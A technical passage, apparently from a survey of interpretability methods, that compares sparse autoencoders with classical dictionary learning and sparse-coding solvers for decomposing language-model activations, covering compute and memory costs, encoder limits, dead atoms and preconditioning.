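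The convergence proof for the subsampled method also does not carry over directly. It assumes that the Gram matrix has no eigenvalue near zero. An overcomplete dictionary always violates this assumption because its Gram matrix has $m$ rows but a rank of at most $d$. Adding a small squared penalty on the coefficients restores the assumption. The proof also requires the method to average its estimates for each activation over repeated visits with different masks. The version of this averaging that needs the least memory stores $m$ numbers per activation, or 4.2 petabytes in the worked example.

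## Replacing the solver with a trained encoder

The online method needs an $m$ by $m$ matrix $\mathbf{A}$ for its dictionary update, and a fast solver needs a Gram matrix of the same size. A sparse autoencoder needs neither, because it replaces the solver with an encoder matrix as large as the dictionary and trains the encoder and dictionary together by gradient descent. Training takes much less computation, but the codes are less accurate than a solver's.

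### One training step

Take a TopK SAE of the size in the worked example, with 2,304-dimensional activations, 131,072 atoms and 40 nonzeros per code. For every activation in the batch, a training step does the following:

1. Multiply the activation by the encoder matrix $W$ to get one score per atom. This takes $dm$, or about $3 \times 10^8$, multiplications.
2. Keep the 40 largest scores as the code $a$ and set the rest to zero.
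3. Add up the 40 matching decoder columns, weighted by their coefficients, and subtract the sum from the activation. This takes $kd$, or 92,160, multiplications and leaves the residual $r$.
4. Compute the gradients of the squared error, which are $-2a_j r$ for atom $j$ and $-2(d_j^\top r)\,x$ for row $j$ of the encoder. Both are zero for every atom outside the code.

The program then updates the weights with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts each weight's step size based on the recent size of its gradients. It discards the activations and codes and loads the next batch.

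Steps 3 and 4 together take about 370,000 multiplications, or 0.1 percent of the encoder product. The earlier estimate allowed five products per activation because a simple program ignores the zeros and runs every part as a dense product. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide et al., 2024) reports that OpenAI's researchers wrote routines that use the zeros to speed up everything except the encoder's forward pass. With such routines, a training step takes little more than one encoder pass per activation. The online method takes three to four, and only if its batches are as large as the dictionary.

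In the two-atom example from the previous section, one gradient step moves the SAE's dictionary only part of the way to the correct direction. The dictionary starts as $d_1 = (1,0)$ and $d_2 = (0,1)$, the encoder starts as its transpose, and the activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$ with $k = 1$. The encoder picks $d_2$ with coefficient 1.6, which leaves the residual $(1.2, 0)$. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, $d_2$ moves to $(0.384, 1)$, or $(0.36, 0.93)$ after rescaling to length one. The online method reached the correct direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$, in a single update. The encoder row for $d_2$ does not move in this step, because the residual is perpendicular to $d_2$, which makes the row's gradient zero. It starts to move in the next step, once the atom has changed. An SAE makes up for such small steps by taking many of them, nearly 2 million over 8 billion activations with batches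 of 4,096.

The encoder and decoder together have about 604 million weights, which take 2.4 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Adam stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient, which brings the total to 7.2 gigabytes. In general, the weights and averages take $24dm$ bytes and $\mathbf{A}$ takes $4m^2$, so $\mathbf{A}$ is larger once $m$ exceeds $6d$, or 13,824 atoms here.

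| Atoms $m$ | SAE weights and Adam averages | Scores for 4,096 activations | $\mathbf{A}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 7.2 GB | 2.1 GB | 69 GB |
| 524,288 | 29 GB | 8.6 GB | 1.1 TB |
| 16.8 million | 0.93 TB | 275 GB | 1.1 PB |

None of these figures depends on $N$. At 16.8 million atoms, the SAE needs about a dozen 80-gigabyte GPUs to store its weights and averages, while $\mathbf{A}$ alone would need about 14,000.

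### When the encoder becomes the bottleneck

The product $dm$ is much smaller than what a solver needs, but it is still large for wide dictionaries. With 16.8 million atoms, it is $3.9 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications per activation, so 8 billion activations take 36 days at the assumed $10^{14}$ multiplications a second. Wider dictionaries also need more data. If the amount of data grows as $m^{0.6}$, as OpenAI's researchers found for GPT-2 small, total computation grows as $m^{1.6}$, so doubling the dictionary size roughly triples the computation.

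Memory is similarly limited. Mudide and colleagues identify the stored scores as the memory bottleneck in OpenAI's implementation. For a batch of $B$ activations, the scores take $4Bm$ bytes, which is more than the weights and Adam averages combined when $B$ exceeds $6d$. For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, that happens at about 4,600 activations.

To avoid computing every score, Mudide and colleagues split the dictionary among several small SAEs, called experts. A router, a matrix with one row per expert, picks the most probable expert for each activation, and only that expert encodes and reconstructs it. The output is multiplied by the router's probability so that gradients reach the router, and an extra loss term penalizes uneven use of the experts. With $E$ experts, encoding takes $dm/E + dE$ multiplications. Splitting the worked example's dictionary among 64 experts would reduce this from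 302 million to 4.9 million.

Switch SAEs were tested on layer 8 of GPT-2 small with about 820 million tokens. In one comparison, every expert had 24,576 atoms, as many as the whole ordinary SAE, so a Switch SAE with eight experts had eight times the atoms for about the same computation. It gave lower error than a TopK SAE at the same sparsity. In another comparison, all the SAEs had 24,576 atoms in total. The Switch SAEs with 16 to 128 experts were consistently worse than the TopK SAE, though mostly better than older types that use ReLU. With 128 experts, each expert has only 192 atoms for 768 dimensions, so it isn't overcomplete. The Switch SAE still performs about as well as a ReLU SAE with up to 128 times less computation, which suggests that activations fall into groups that need rather different atoms.

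However, the groups overlap, so a feature that occurs in several of them needs a copy in each. Mudide and colleagues counted atoms whose inner product with their nearest neighbour was above 0.9. These made up 5 to 10 percent of the atoms in the Switch SAEs and essentially none in the TopK SAE. The gap between Switch SAEs and an ordinary SAE of the same width shrank as the dictionaries grew. Switch SAEs did worse on the outputs of attention and feed-forward layers than on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

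Routing could in principle help a classical method even more. Atoms from different experts never appear in the same code, so $\mathbf{A}$ would consist of $E$ separate blocks with $(m/E)^2$ entries each. With 64 experts, $\mathbf{A}$ would shrink from 69 gigabytes to about 1. Mudide and colleagues compared only autoencoders, so their results don't show whether the solver would still find good codes.

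*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) reduces the product by making the atoms sparse. Each atom has only a few nonzero entries, at randomly chosen positions, and training sets their values. On Qwen2.5-3B, atoms with seven nonzero entries needed 293 times fewer decoder weights and kept 84 percent of the dense SAE's score on a measure of how well the language model works with reconstructed activations. Sparse atoms also reduce the computation in each step of matching pursuit by the same factor, since most of it goes into the inner product with every atom. But a 16 percent loss is large for a method meant to describe the model faithfully.

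### Why Anthropic passed over the classical methods

Bricken and colleagues tried several classical methods before choosing the autoencoder in 2023. They reported that these methods had "significant issues with overfitting", meaning the dictionary fits the training activations better than new ones. They mention this briefly in their introduction, without naming the methods or giving figures, so readers can't tell how serious the overfitting was.

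A solver with too little data may overfit. It fits each activation, including the noise, as closely as the sparsity limit allows, and an atom that appears in only a few codes is then fitted to that noise. More data should fix this. In synthetic tests with 100 features, Barin-Pacela and colleagues scored a classical learner by how closely its codes matched the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match. It scored about 0.5 after training on 100 vectors and about 0.98 after 1,000. Overfitting is therefore partly a problem of scale, because a method too slow to process enough data will overfit more.

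Bricken and colleagues' main practical reason for using a trained encoder was scale. They wanted to use billions of activations to find rare features, and the autoencoder processed them easily. The operation counts support this reason most strongly for very wide dictionaries, where $\mathbf{A}$ no longer fits in memory. At 16,384 atoms, $\mathbf{A}$ takes only 1 gigabyte, and their main analysis used 4,096 atoms.

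They also chose an encoder because they worried that iterative methods might be "too strong" and recover features from the activations that the language model itself cannot access. Such a feature would play no part in the model's computation, and an atom for it would mislead anyone trying to explain the model's behaviour. A neuron in a feed-forward layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds an offset and applies a nonlinear function, which is almost exactly what one unit of an SAE's encoder does, so a neuron could detect any feature that an SAE unit can. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) likewise argues that a network is unlikely to use features that only an iterative algorithm can extract.

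### Testing the argument that solvers are too strong

A solver can in theory recover more features than a linear reading can. Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a result by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng from 2026 for linear readouts. Ignoring constants, the number of dimensions that such a readout needs is about

$$\frac{k^2}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{m}{k}.$$

For the worked example, this bound is about 3,500 dimensions, while a solver needs about 320 by the $k\ln(m/k)$ rule given earlier. The activations have 2,304 dimensions, which is between the two, so a solver might find features that a linear readout would miss. The threshold in an SAE unit makes it somewhat stronger than a purely linear readout, so the bound doesn't apply to it exactly.

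Bricken and colleagues support their worry by noting that exact compressed sensing is NP-hard, "which the neural network certainly isn't doing", but practical solvers don't solve the problem exactly either. Matching pursuit builds a code with 40 nonzeros in 40 simple steps, and a language model has dozens of layers in which it could perform a few such steps. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) similarly argue in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the one-layer encoder is too restrictive, because the activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. This shows that a model could read features in several steps, but not that it does.

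They also trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms, each with a different encoder, on GPT-2 Small's layer 9 activations for 406 million tokens. The first encoder was that of an ordinary SAE, and the second was a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one extra hidden layer. The third was the locally competitive algorithm (LCA), an iterative solver that ran for 100 steps on each batch.

To judge interpretability, they sampled 500 atoms from each dictionary and had GPT-4o write an explanation of each atom from the tokens that activate it most and the output tokens it promotes. Another copy of GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict which new examples would activate the atom. The interpretability score is the F1 score of these predictions, which is 1 if every prediction is right.

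| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Nonzeros per code | Unused atoms | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| LCA | 0.070 | about 18.6 above $10^{-5}$ | none | about 0.6 |

The solver's error is hard to compare with the other two at equal sparsity because none of its coefficients was exactly zero. Most were extremely small, and the figure of 18.6 comes from ignoring those below $10^{-5}$. O'Neill and colleagues also say that they had not optimised the solver for this scale. The solver matched the SAE on interpretability, and the MLP did much better than both. If stronger encoders mostly found meaningless patterns, one would expect lower scores.

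O'Neill and colleagues conclude that their findings refute the assumption that interpretability requires simple encoders. That is reasonable, but it doesn't resolve the concern of Bricken and colleagues, because people can often describe a pattern in the text that activates an atom even if later layers ignore that pattern. A better test is to change an atom's coefficient and check whether the model's output changes as the atom's description predicts. Bricken and colleagues list interpretable downstream effects among their criteria for a good decomposition, and note that researchers can use these effects as a check because SAE training never uses them. The same check works on a dictionary learned with a solver. Researchers can therefore test individual atoms for being "too strong" instead of ruling out a whole class of methods in advance.

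### From LISTA to the one-layer encoder

The idea of training a network to imitate a sparse solver is older than its use on language models. In 2010 Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun introduced LISTA, short for learned ISTA. They started from the ISTA iteration and turned each iteration into a layer of a network:

$$a^{(i+1)} = S_{\theta_i}\big(U_i\, a^{(i)} + V_i\, x\big).$$

Setting $U_i = I - \eta D^\top D$, $V_i = \eta D^\top$ and $\theta_i = \eta\lambda$ in every layer gives ISTA exactly. LISTA instead learns these matrices and thresholds from data, separately for each layer. According to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, it matches the quality of FISTA's codes in 10 to 20 layers, while FISTA needs more than 100 iterations.

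If the code starts at zero, the first layer reduces to $S_{\theta}(Vx)$, one matrix product followed by a threshold. Apart from the treatment of negative numbers, this is the encoder of an SAE, so an SAE stops after one layer of LISTA. In the three-atom example with $x = (1.2, 1.6)$, one ISTA iteration gave $(0.55, 0.75, 0.95)$, which uses all three atoms, although the correct code uses only $d_3$. The atoms begin to compete only in the next layer, when $U$ multiplies a nonzero code.

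More layers would improve the codes, but each learned $U$ has $m^2$ entries. In the worked example that is 69 gigabytes per layer, not counting Adam's moving averages, so LISTA in this form brings back the memory problem that the SAE avoids. LISTA also assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas an SAE has to learn the dictionary and the encoder together.

### A proof that one pass is not enough

*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) states that the amortisation gap is zero only if the encoder returns an optimal code for every activation. O'Neill and colleagues proved that an SAE's encoder cannot do this for all sparse codes.

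A small example shows why. Suppose three atoms lie in the plane at angles of 120 degrees, so that any two have inner product $-\tfrac12$, and each code may use at most two of them, with positive coefficients. Every point then has exactly one code. Suppose also that the encoder is the transpose of the dictionary followed by ReLU. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, the scores are $(1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$, and ReLU returns the correct code, $(1, 0, 0)$. If features 1 and 2 are both present, each with strength 1, the scores are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, -1)$, and the encoder returns $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$ because each feature lowers the other's score. Doubling the encoder weights would correct this code but make the code for a single feature wrong. Orthogonal matching pursuit finds $(1, 1, 0)$ in two steps because it refits both coefficients together.

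The general proof uses the same reasoning. Let $P = WD$. Then $P_{ij}$ is the score of unit $i$ when feature $j$ is present alone with strength 1. To encode single features correctly, $P$ must have ones on the diagonal and zero or negative entries everywhere else. When features $i$ and $j$ are both present with strength 1, their scores add, so unit $i$ has the score $1 + P_{ij}$. The correct coefficient is 1, so $P_{ij}$ must be zero. This holds for every pair, so $P$ must be the $m$ by $m$ identity matrix, which has rank $m$. But $WD$ passes through only $d$ dimensions, so its rank is at most $d$, which is smaller than $m$.

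Offsets do not help, because a unit with a nonzero offset cannot output the correct coefficient for two different strengths of the same feature. TopK does not help either if the strengths can vary, because the coefficients it keeps still contain interference from the other features.

This is a worst-case result about exact recovery. It does not give the size of the gap, so an encoder that is slightly wrong on a few rare combinations would be consistent with the theorem. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge earlier proofs that a one-layer encoder close to the true dictionary finds the right atoms with high probability when the codes are random, and they note that the theorem does not apply to encoders with several layers.

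To measure the gap, they generated synthetic data with a known dictionary. The basic setting had 16 features in 8 dimensions with 3 active at a time. They matched each learned feature to a true one and averaged the correlations between the pairs, a measure called the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect recovery. This produced the following results:

- When they trained the encoders directly on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder.
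- When they supplied the true dictionary, MLPs scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE. Optimising the code separately for each input, starting from the SAE's code, did best of all.
- When the methods had to learn both codes and dictionary, iterative sparse coding scored more than 10 percent higher than the others on the codes. On the dictionary, sparse coding and the MLP both beat the SAE by about 10 percent.

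Sparse coding kept its advantage in almost every combination of sizes tested, and the advantage was largest where theory predicts that a solver can recover the codes. It shrank when some features were much more common than others, as in language models. In a larger test with 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, the gap between the MLP and the SAE grew slightly.

These numbers need some caution. The paper describes the nonzero coefficients as normally distributed, so about half would be negative, and a ReLU encoder cannot output negative numbers. Part of sparse coding's lead may therefore come from its ability to use negative coefficients. The sizes tested are also tiny compared with a real SAE, and the larger test did not include a solver.

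### Separating the dictionary from the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used synthetic data to find out which part of an SAE fails. They drew between 50 and 10,000 features, with ten active at a time in the main tests, and gave each active feature a random strength between 0 and 1. They then used a random matrix to compress the features into the number of dimensions a solver needs in theory, for example 47 dimensions for 100 features.

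Another experiment tested whether the methods cope with new combinations of features. Feature 1 never appeared with any feature from the second half of the list in the training data, but appeared only with those features in the test data. A classifier had to predict from the codes whether feature 1 exceeded 0.5. A method can do well on familiar data by using features that usually accompany feature 1, but this shortcut fails on the test set.

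FISTA run with the true dictionary, which gives the best possible result, reached an MCC of at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and about 97 percent accuracy on new ones at every size, so the problem is solvable. The classical learner, which alternates between computing codes with FISTA and updating the dictionary, did well up to about 500 features, with 92 percent accuracy on new combinations against 83 percent for a linear classifier applied directly to the compressed vectors. Its MCC then fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. The SAEs did worse than the classical learner at the sizes where it worked, and they did not consistently beat the linear classifier at any size.

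Their dictionaries explain much of this. With 100 features, the classical learner's atoms reached an average cosine above 0.9 with the true directions, and most SAE types levelled off lower, though the TopK SAE reached 0.93. With 5,000 features, both the SAEs and the classical learner reached only about 0.2 to 0.35. The SAEs also selected the wrong atoms. At this size, the ReLU SAE activated about 120 per input, of which roughly one was correct, and the TopK SAE activated ten, almost all of them wrong.

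Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning dictionaries at scale is the central open problem, but their tests of scale used only 5,000 training vectors. With ten active features per vector, each feature appears about 500 times in that sample if there are 100 features, but only 10 times if there are 5,000 and 5 times if there are 10,000. In their test of sample size, the classical learner reached an MCC of only 0.5 with 100 features and 100 vectors, where each feature also appears about 10 times. Some of its failure at large scale is therefore probably due to too little data. A fair test at 10,000 features would need at least 100,000 vectors to give each feature the 100 appearances that were enough with 100 features.

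A shortage of data does not explain the SAEs' results at small scale. With 100 features, raising the number of training vectors from 100 to 100,000 improved the ReLU and TopK SAEs only slightly, and their MCC stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45. JumpReLU SAEs, which set scores below a learned threshold to zero, got worse.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also added a hidden layer to an SAE encoder in a toy setting with three features in two dimensions. The encoder reconstructed the features almost perfectly for combinations it had seen in training, but got a new combination completely wrong because it mapped those inputs onto the familiar ones. The MLP encoders of O'Neill and colleagues may fail in the same way, since their tests did not include new combinations. A solver avoids this kind of overfitting once the dictionary is fixed, because it has no training distribution.

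The true features of real activations are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained classifiers on each method's codes for eight text classification tasks. They used dictionaries of 2,048 atoms for layer 4 of Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 16,384 atoms for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
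| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE codes | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| FISTA codes on a classically learned dictionary | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma the classical method beat the TopK SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, so it is at least competitive at 16,384 atoms. Its lead over raw activations was under 0.2 points on both models, which is too small to matter in practice. The tasks don't deliberately include new combinations, so they don't test the failure seen on the synthetic data. High accuracy shows that the codes preserve information about the text, but not that single atoms match features.

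### How much of the gap comes from the codes

Researchers can replace a trained SAE's encoder with a solver, while keeping its dictionary, to measure how much quality is lost because of the encoder alone. They can also then change the number of nonzeros without retraining. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* uses this to plot a curve of sparsity against quality from one dictionary.

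*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports the largest test of this kind. "Dark matter" here means the part of an activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The researchers took Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 nonzeros per code, and replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a relative of orthogonal matching pursuit that needs less computation. For each activation, the solver used exactly as many nonzeros as the SAE had. The unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5 percent, and the part of the error that no linear function of the activation can predict hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the solver mainly corrected simple errors such as shrinkage.

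The synthetic results of Barin-Pacela and colleagues support the same conclusion for large dictionaries. With 5,000 features, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had an MCC of about 0.25. Running FISTA on the same dictionaries with the best penalty raised it to 0.4, and FISTA with the true dictionary reached about 0.95. Better codes alone therefore closed about a fifth of the gap, and the rest required a better dictionary.

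When the dictionary is good, most of the loss can come from the codes. This seems to have happened with 100 features, where the TopK SAE's atoms were nearly right but only about half the atoms it selected were correct. Its own codes scored 0.35 to 0.45 in the test of sample size, while classical learning that started from its dictionary began at about 0.87, though these figures come from separate experiments and may not be strictly comparable. Mendoza-Smith likewise attributes part of the remaining error of sparse-atom SAEs to the encoder, and found that orthogonal matching pursuit improved their reconstructions more than any other solver tested. A better solver helps more when the atoms are close to correct, since no choice of coefficients can repair atoms that point in the wrong directions.

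For the wide SAEs that researchers use on language models, swapping in a solver after training therefore recovers little. But this understates how much the encoder limits the SAE, because the encoder also affects which dictionary the SAE learns. Each atom's gradient depends on the codes, so an encoder that selects the wrong atoms also trains the wrong atoms. When O'Neill and colleagues had the methods learn both the codes and the dictionary, iterative coding produced a dictionary about 10 percent better than the SAE's, a benefit that experiments on a frozen dictionary cannot detect.

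## Handling atoms that are rarely or never used

Training updates an atom only through the codes that use it, so an atom that appears in no code stops changing and is called dead. Dead atoms take up as much memory and encoder computation as live ones but contribute nothing to the reconstruction, and they become more common as dictionaries grow. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* notes that only 12 million of the 34 million atoms in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive.

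### How atoms die

Classical methods and SAEs both stop updating an unused atom. K-SVD has no activations to fit the atom to, online dictionary learning would have to divide by zero to update it, and in a TopK SAE the atom's gradient is zero.

The earlier example with two atoms and one nonzero per code shows how a small disadvantage can become permanent. The unused atom $d_1$ starts with an inner product of 1.2 with the activation, against 1.6 for $d_2$. The update turns $d_2$ towards the activation and raises its inner product to 2, which leaves $d_1$ further behind. Unless other activations point more towards $d_1$, it never gets an update.

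Some SAE atoms are dead before training starts. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained identical SAEs on activations from GPT-2 and AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. Almost no atoms were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were on AlphaFold3. The paper attributes the difference to a few activation dimensions with extreme values, which give all activations a large shared offset.

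Suppose every activation is a fixed vector of length 10 plus a varying part of length at most 1. An encoder row of length one whose cosine with the fixed vector is $-0.2$ gets a score of $-2$ from the fixed part and at most 1 from the varying part, so its total score is always negative and ReLU always returns zero. Subtracting the mean activation before encoding would remove the fixed part. Other atoms have positive scores but never rank among the $k$ highest. The paper found that these atoms can revive during training, once the atoms that outrank them shrink.

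### Counting how often each atom fires

To find dead atoms, a program counts the tokens since each atom last had a nonzero coefficient. After each batch, it adds the batch size to every atom's count and resets the counts of the atoms that fired. For 131,072 atoms, the counts take half a megabyte of memory.

The program then needs a threshold for how long an atom can go without firing before it counts as dead. OpenAI's researchers use 10 million tokens. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), which trains TopK SAEs on the activations of a weather forecasting model, uses 5 million activations.

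No threshold fully separates dead atoms from rare ones. An atom that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37 percent chance of not firing in any given 10 million. A run of 8 billion tokens contains 800 such windows, so the atom would look dead in about 290 of them. If the program replaced the atom each time, it could never learn the feature.

Rare atoms can be valuable. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found an atom for a raised hemidiaphragm (one half of the diaphragm) that fired on only 159 of 500,000 samples. Its description predicted where it fired with an F1 score of 0.97, among the best in the dictionary. The study also found no correlation between how often atoms fire and how interpretable they are. These results are compatible with the uninterpretable cluster that Bricken and colleagues found at a density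 of $10^{-7}$, because the hemidiaphragm atom fires about 3,000 times as often as the atoms in that cluster.

### Replacing dead atoms

The simplest remedy, which Mairal and colleagues describe as common practice, is to replace an unused atom with a randomly chosen training point, scaled to length one. The new atom then points exactly along at least that training point. If the old atom was ever used, the program should also clear its entries in $\mathbf{A}$ and $\mathbf{B}$. The online update computes an atom's new direction from these sums and the other atoms, without using its current direction, so leftover sums would overwrite the replacement in the next sweep.

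An unused atom is better replaced with the residual of a random activation than with the activation itself, which consists mostly of things the dictionary already represents. Suppose an activation contains 5 units of a common feature that already has an atom and 1 unit of a perpendicular rare feature that has none. The activation has a cosine of 0.98 with the common feature and only 0.20 with the rare one, so using it would add a near-duplicate atom. The residual left after subtracting the common feature points exactly along the rare one.

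A 2016 paper in the *Proceedings of the third "international Traveling Workshop on Interactions between Sparse models and Technology"* compared replacement strategies for K-SVD and similar methods on image patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Replacing unused atoms with random ones gave a lower error than leaving them alone, and replacing them with the worst-represented patch gave a clearly lower error still. With small dictionaries it was better to replace atoms during the dictionary update, and with larger ones to replace them all afterwards. In language models, the worst-represented activations may simply be unusually long activation vectors, so it may be necessary to filter these out or compare errors relative to length.

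Bricken and colleagues use the same idea for SAEs and call it resampling. They periodically look for units that have not fired in many steps, and reset their encoder weights to match activations that the SAE reconstructs badly. They report that this gave better results because more of the dictionary represented something. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) writes out a simple version for TopK SAEs:

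1. Find all atoms whose firing count is zero.
2. Draw one random activation for each of them, compute its residual under the current SAE, and scale the residual to length one.
3. Use this vector $u$ as the new atom.
4. Set the atom's encoder row to $0.1u$ and its offset to zero.

This version picks the activations uniformly, so it relies on the residual for information about what the dictionary is missing. The short encoder row gives the new atom low scores at first, so it is less likely to displace established atoms. These low scores could also keep it out of the top $k$ and cause it to die again.

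### The auxiliary loss

OpenAI's researchers avoid abrupt replacement with two changes to training. They initialise the encoder as the transpose of the dictionary, so each unit starts out responding to activations that point along its own atom. They also add an auxiliary loss, which trains dead atoms to reconstruct the SAE's error. For each activation, the program computes the residual $e = x - \hat{x}$, finds the dead atoms with the highest scores, and uses their scores as coefficients $a^{\text{dead}}$:

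$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - D a^{\text{dead}} \rVert_2^2 .$$

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) uses typical settings of $\alpha = 1/32$, up to 256 dead atoms per activation, and a threshold of 10 million activations. The program holds $e$ fixed as a target, so the second term directly changes only the selected dead atoms, their encoder rows and the shared vector $b$. At the paper's recorded checkpoints, no SAE had more than 3 dead atoms out of 16,384.

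The extra computation is small because the encoder has already scored every atom. In the worked example, combining 256 atoms takes about 590,000 multiplications, or 0.2 percent of the number in the encoder product.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that up to 90 percent of atoms were dead without any remedy. With both changes, 7 percent of the atoms in its 16-million-atom SAE were dead, which is still more than a million. These figures come from different SAEs, so they do not measure how much either change contributed.

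Two later papers better isolate the effect of the auxiliary loss. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained SAEs on text embeddings for medical search, with three random seeds per setting, and added the loss to the settings with the most dead atoms. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) switched the loss off as a stress test.

| SAE | Dead without auxiliary loss | Dead with auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
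| *Explanations that Transfer*, 9,216 atoms, $k = 64$ | 29% | 0.4% |
| *Explanations that Transfer*, 9,216 atoms, $k = 128$ | 14% | 2% |
| *Size Doesn't Matter*, three layers of one model | 61 to 83% | about 0% |
| *Size Doesn't Matter*, three layers of Gemma 2 2B | 54 to 69% | – |

*Explanations that Transfer* reports an average of 38 ± 116 dead atoms at $k = 64$, so results differed considerably between seeds. Without the loss, the share of dead atoms fell to 4 percent at $k = 256$ because larger codes use more atoms.

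*Size Doesn't Matter* also tested an encoder that scores atoms by cosine similarity. On Gemma 2 2B, this reduced dead atoms to at most 0.1 percent without an auxiliary loss, but on the other model, between 28 and 72 percent were still dead.

Even with the auxiliary loss, very sparse SAEs still have trouble with dead atoms. In the weather model study, SAEs with a lower $k$ took much longer to revive their dead atoms, and some never revived them all. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, found more dead atoms at 15 nonzeros per code than at higher settings in two variants of the TopK SAE. Many of these atoms fired occasionally, but far less often than the threshold for counting as alive. The paper suggests that training may have settled into a poor local minimum.

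### Why rare atoms learn slowly

An atom that fires occasionally does get gradients, but under plain gradient descent its learning speed is proportional to how often it fires. To see this, hold the codes fixed and consider the average loss $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x - Da\rVert_2^2$. Its gradient with respect to the dictionary is

$$\nabla = -\mathbb{E}\big[(x - Da)\,a^\top\big] = DM - \mathbb{E}[x a^\top], \qquad M = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top].$$

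The matrix $M$ contains the second moments of the codes, meaning the average products of all pairs of coefficients. At the best dictionary for these codes, $D^*$, the gradient is zero, so $\mathbb{E}[xa^\top] = D^*M$ and

$$\nabla = (D - D^*)\,M .$$

A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore multiplies the error $D - D^*$ by $I - \eta M$. If atom $j$ fires on a fraction $p_j$ of tokens and its squared coefficient averages $s_j^2$ on those tokens, then $M_{jj} = p_j s_j^2$. When atoms seldom fire together, the off-diagonal entries of $M$ are small, and each step multiplies the error in atom $j$ by about $1 - \eta\,p_j s_j^2$.

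Suppose the learning rate lets an atom that fires on one token in 100 halve its error in 70 steps. An atom with coefficients of the same size that fires on one token in 10 million needs 7 million steps, or 29 billion tokens with batches of 4,096. The 8 billion tokens in the worked example would reduce its error by only 18 percent, even though its feature appears in them about 800 times. Averaging over those appearances would reduce the noise in the estimate about 28-fold, so the data contain much more information than plain gradient descent extracts.

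*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* proves that if a dictionary has $m$ atoms and the frequency of the $j$-th most common atom is proportional to $j^{-\alpha}$, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least $m^\alpha$ times as long as the fastest to reduce its error by the same fraction. With $\alpha = 1$ and 131,072 atoms, the factor is at least 131,072.

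Most SAEs are trained with Adam, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Adam divides the average gradient by the square root of the average squared gradient. If an atom appears in a small fraction $q$ of batches, the average gradient is proportional to $q$ and the divisor to $\sqrt{q}$, so the step is proportional to $\sqrt{q}$. For known codes, and with Adam's divisors treated as constant, the paper shows that the fastest rate is at least $m^{\alpha/2}$ times the slowest, or about 360 times in the same example.

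Wider dictionaries add to the difficulty because they need smaller steps and many of their additional atoms represent rarer features. OpenAI's researchers found that the largest learning rate at which training converges falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$ for a dictionary of $m$ atoms, so making a dictionary 64 times wider requires steps eight times smaller.

### Dividing by the second moments of the codes

Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $M$ removes the dependence on frequency. The update becomes

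$$D \leftarrow D - \eta\,\nabla M^{-1} = D - \eta\,(D - D^*),$$

so each step multiplies the error in every atom by the same factor, $1 - \eta$. This operation is called preconditioning. It also corrects for atoms that often fire together, through the entries of $M$ off the diagonal.

The online method of Mairal and colleagues already includes this correction, because its matrix $\mathbf{A}$, divided by the number of activations, is an estimate of $M$. SAE training saves memory by not storing $\mathbf{A}$, which takes up 69 gigabytes in the worked example, but it loses the correction.

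One compromise is to store only the diagonal of $M$, which takes $m$ numbers, and divide each atom's gradient by its diagonal entry. This corrects for how often each atom fires but doesn't account for atoms that fire together. Updating those atoms simultaneously can overshoot because their updates correct the same error, so the method still needs a carefully chosen learning rate.

### Preconditioning one batch at a time

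*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026) uses the full correction for an SAE's decoder without storing an $m$ by $m$ matrix. It estimates $M$ from the current batch alone as $ZZ^\top/B$, where $Z$ is the $m$ by $B$ matrix of the batch's codes. This estimate has rank at most $B$, and adding a small multiple of the identity, $\varepsilon I$, makes it invertible.

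The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for inverting such matrices, replaces the inverse of an $m$ by $m$ matrix with that of a $B$ by $B$ matrix. If $R$ holds the residuals, with $d$ rows and $B$ columns, the decoder update simplifies to

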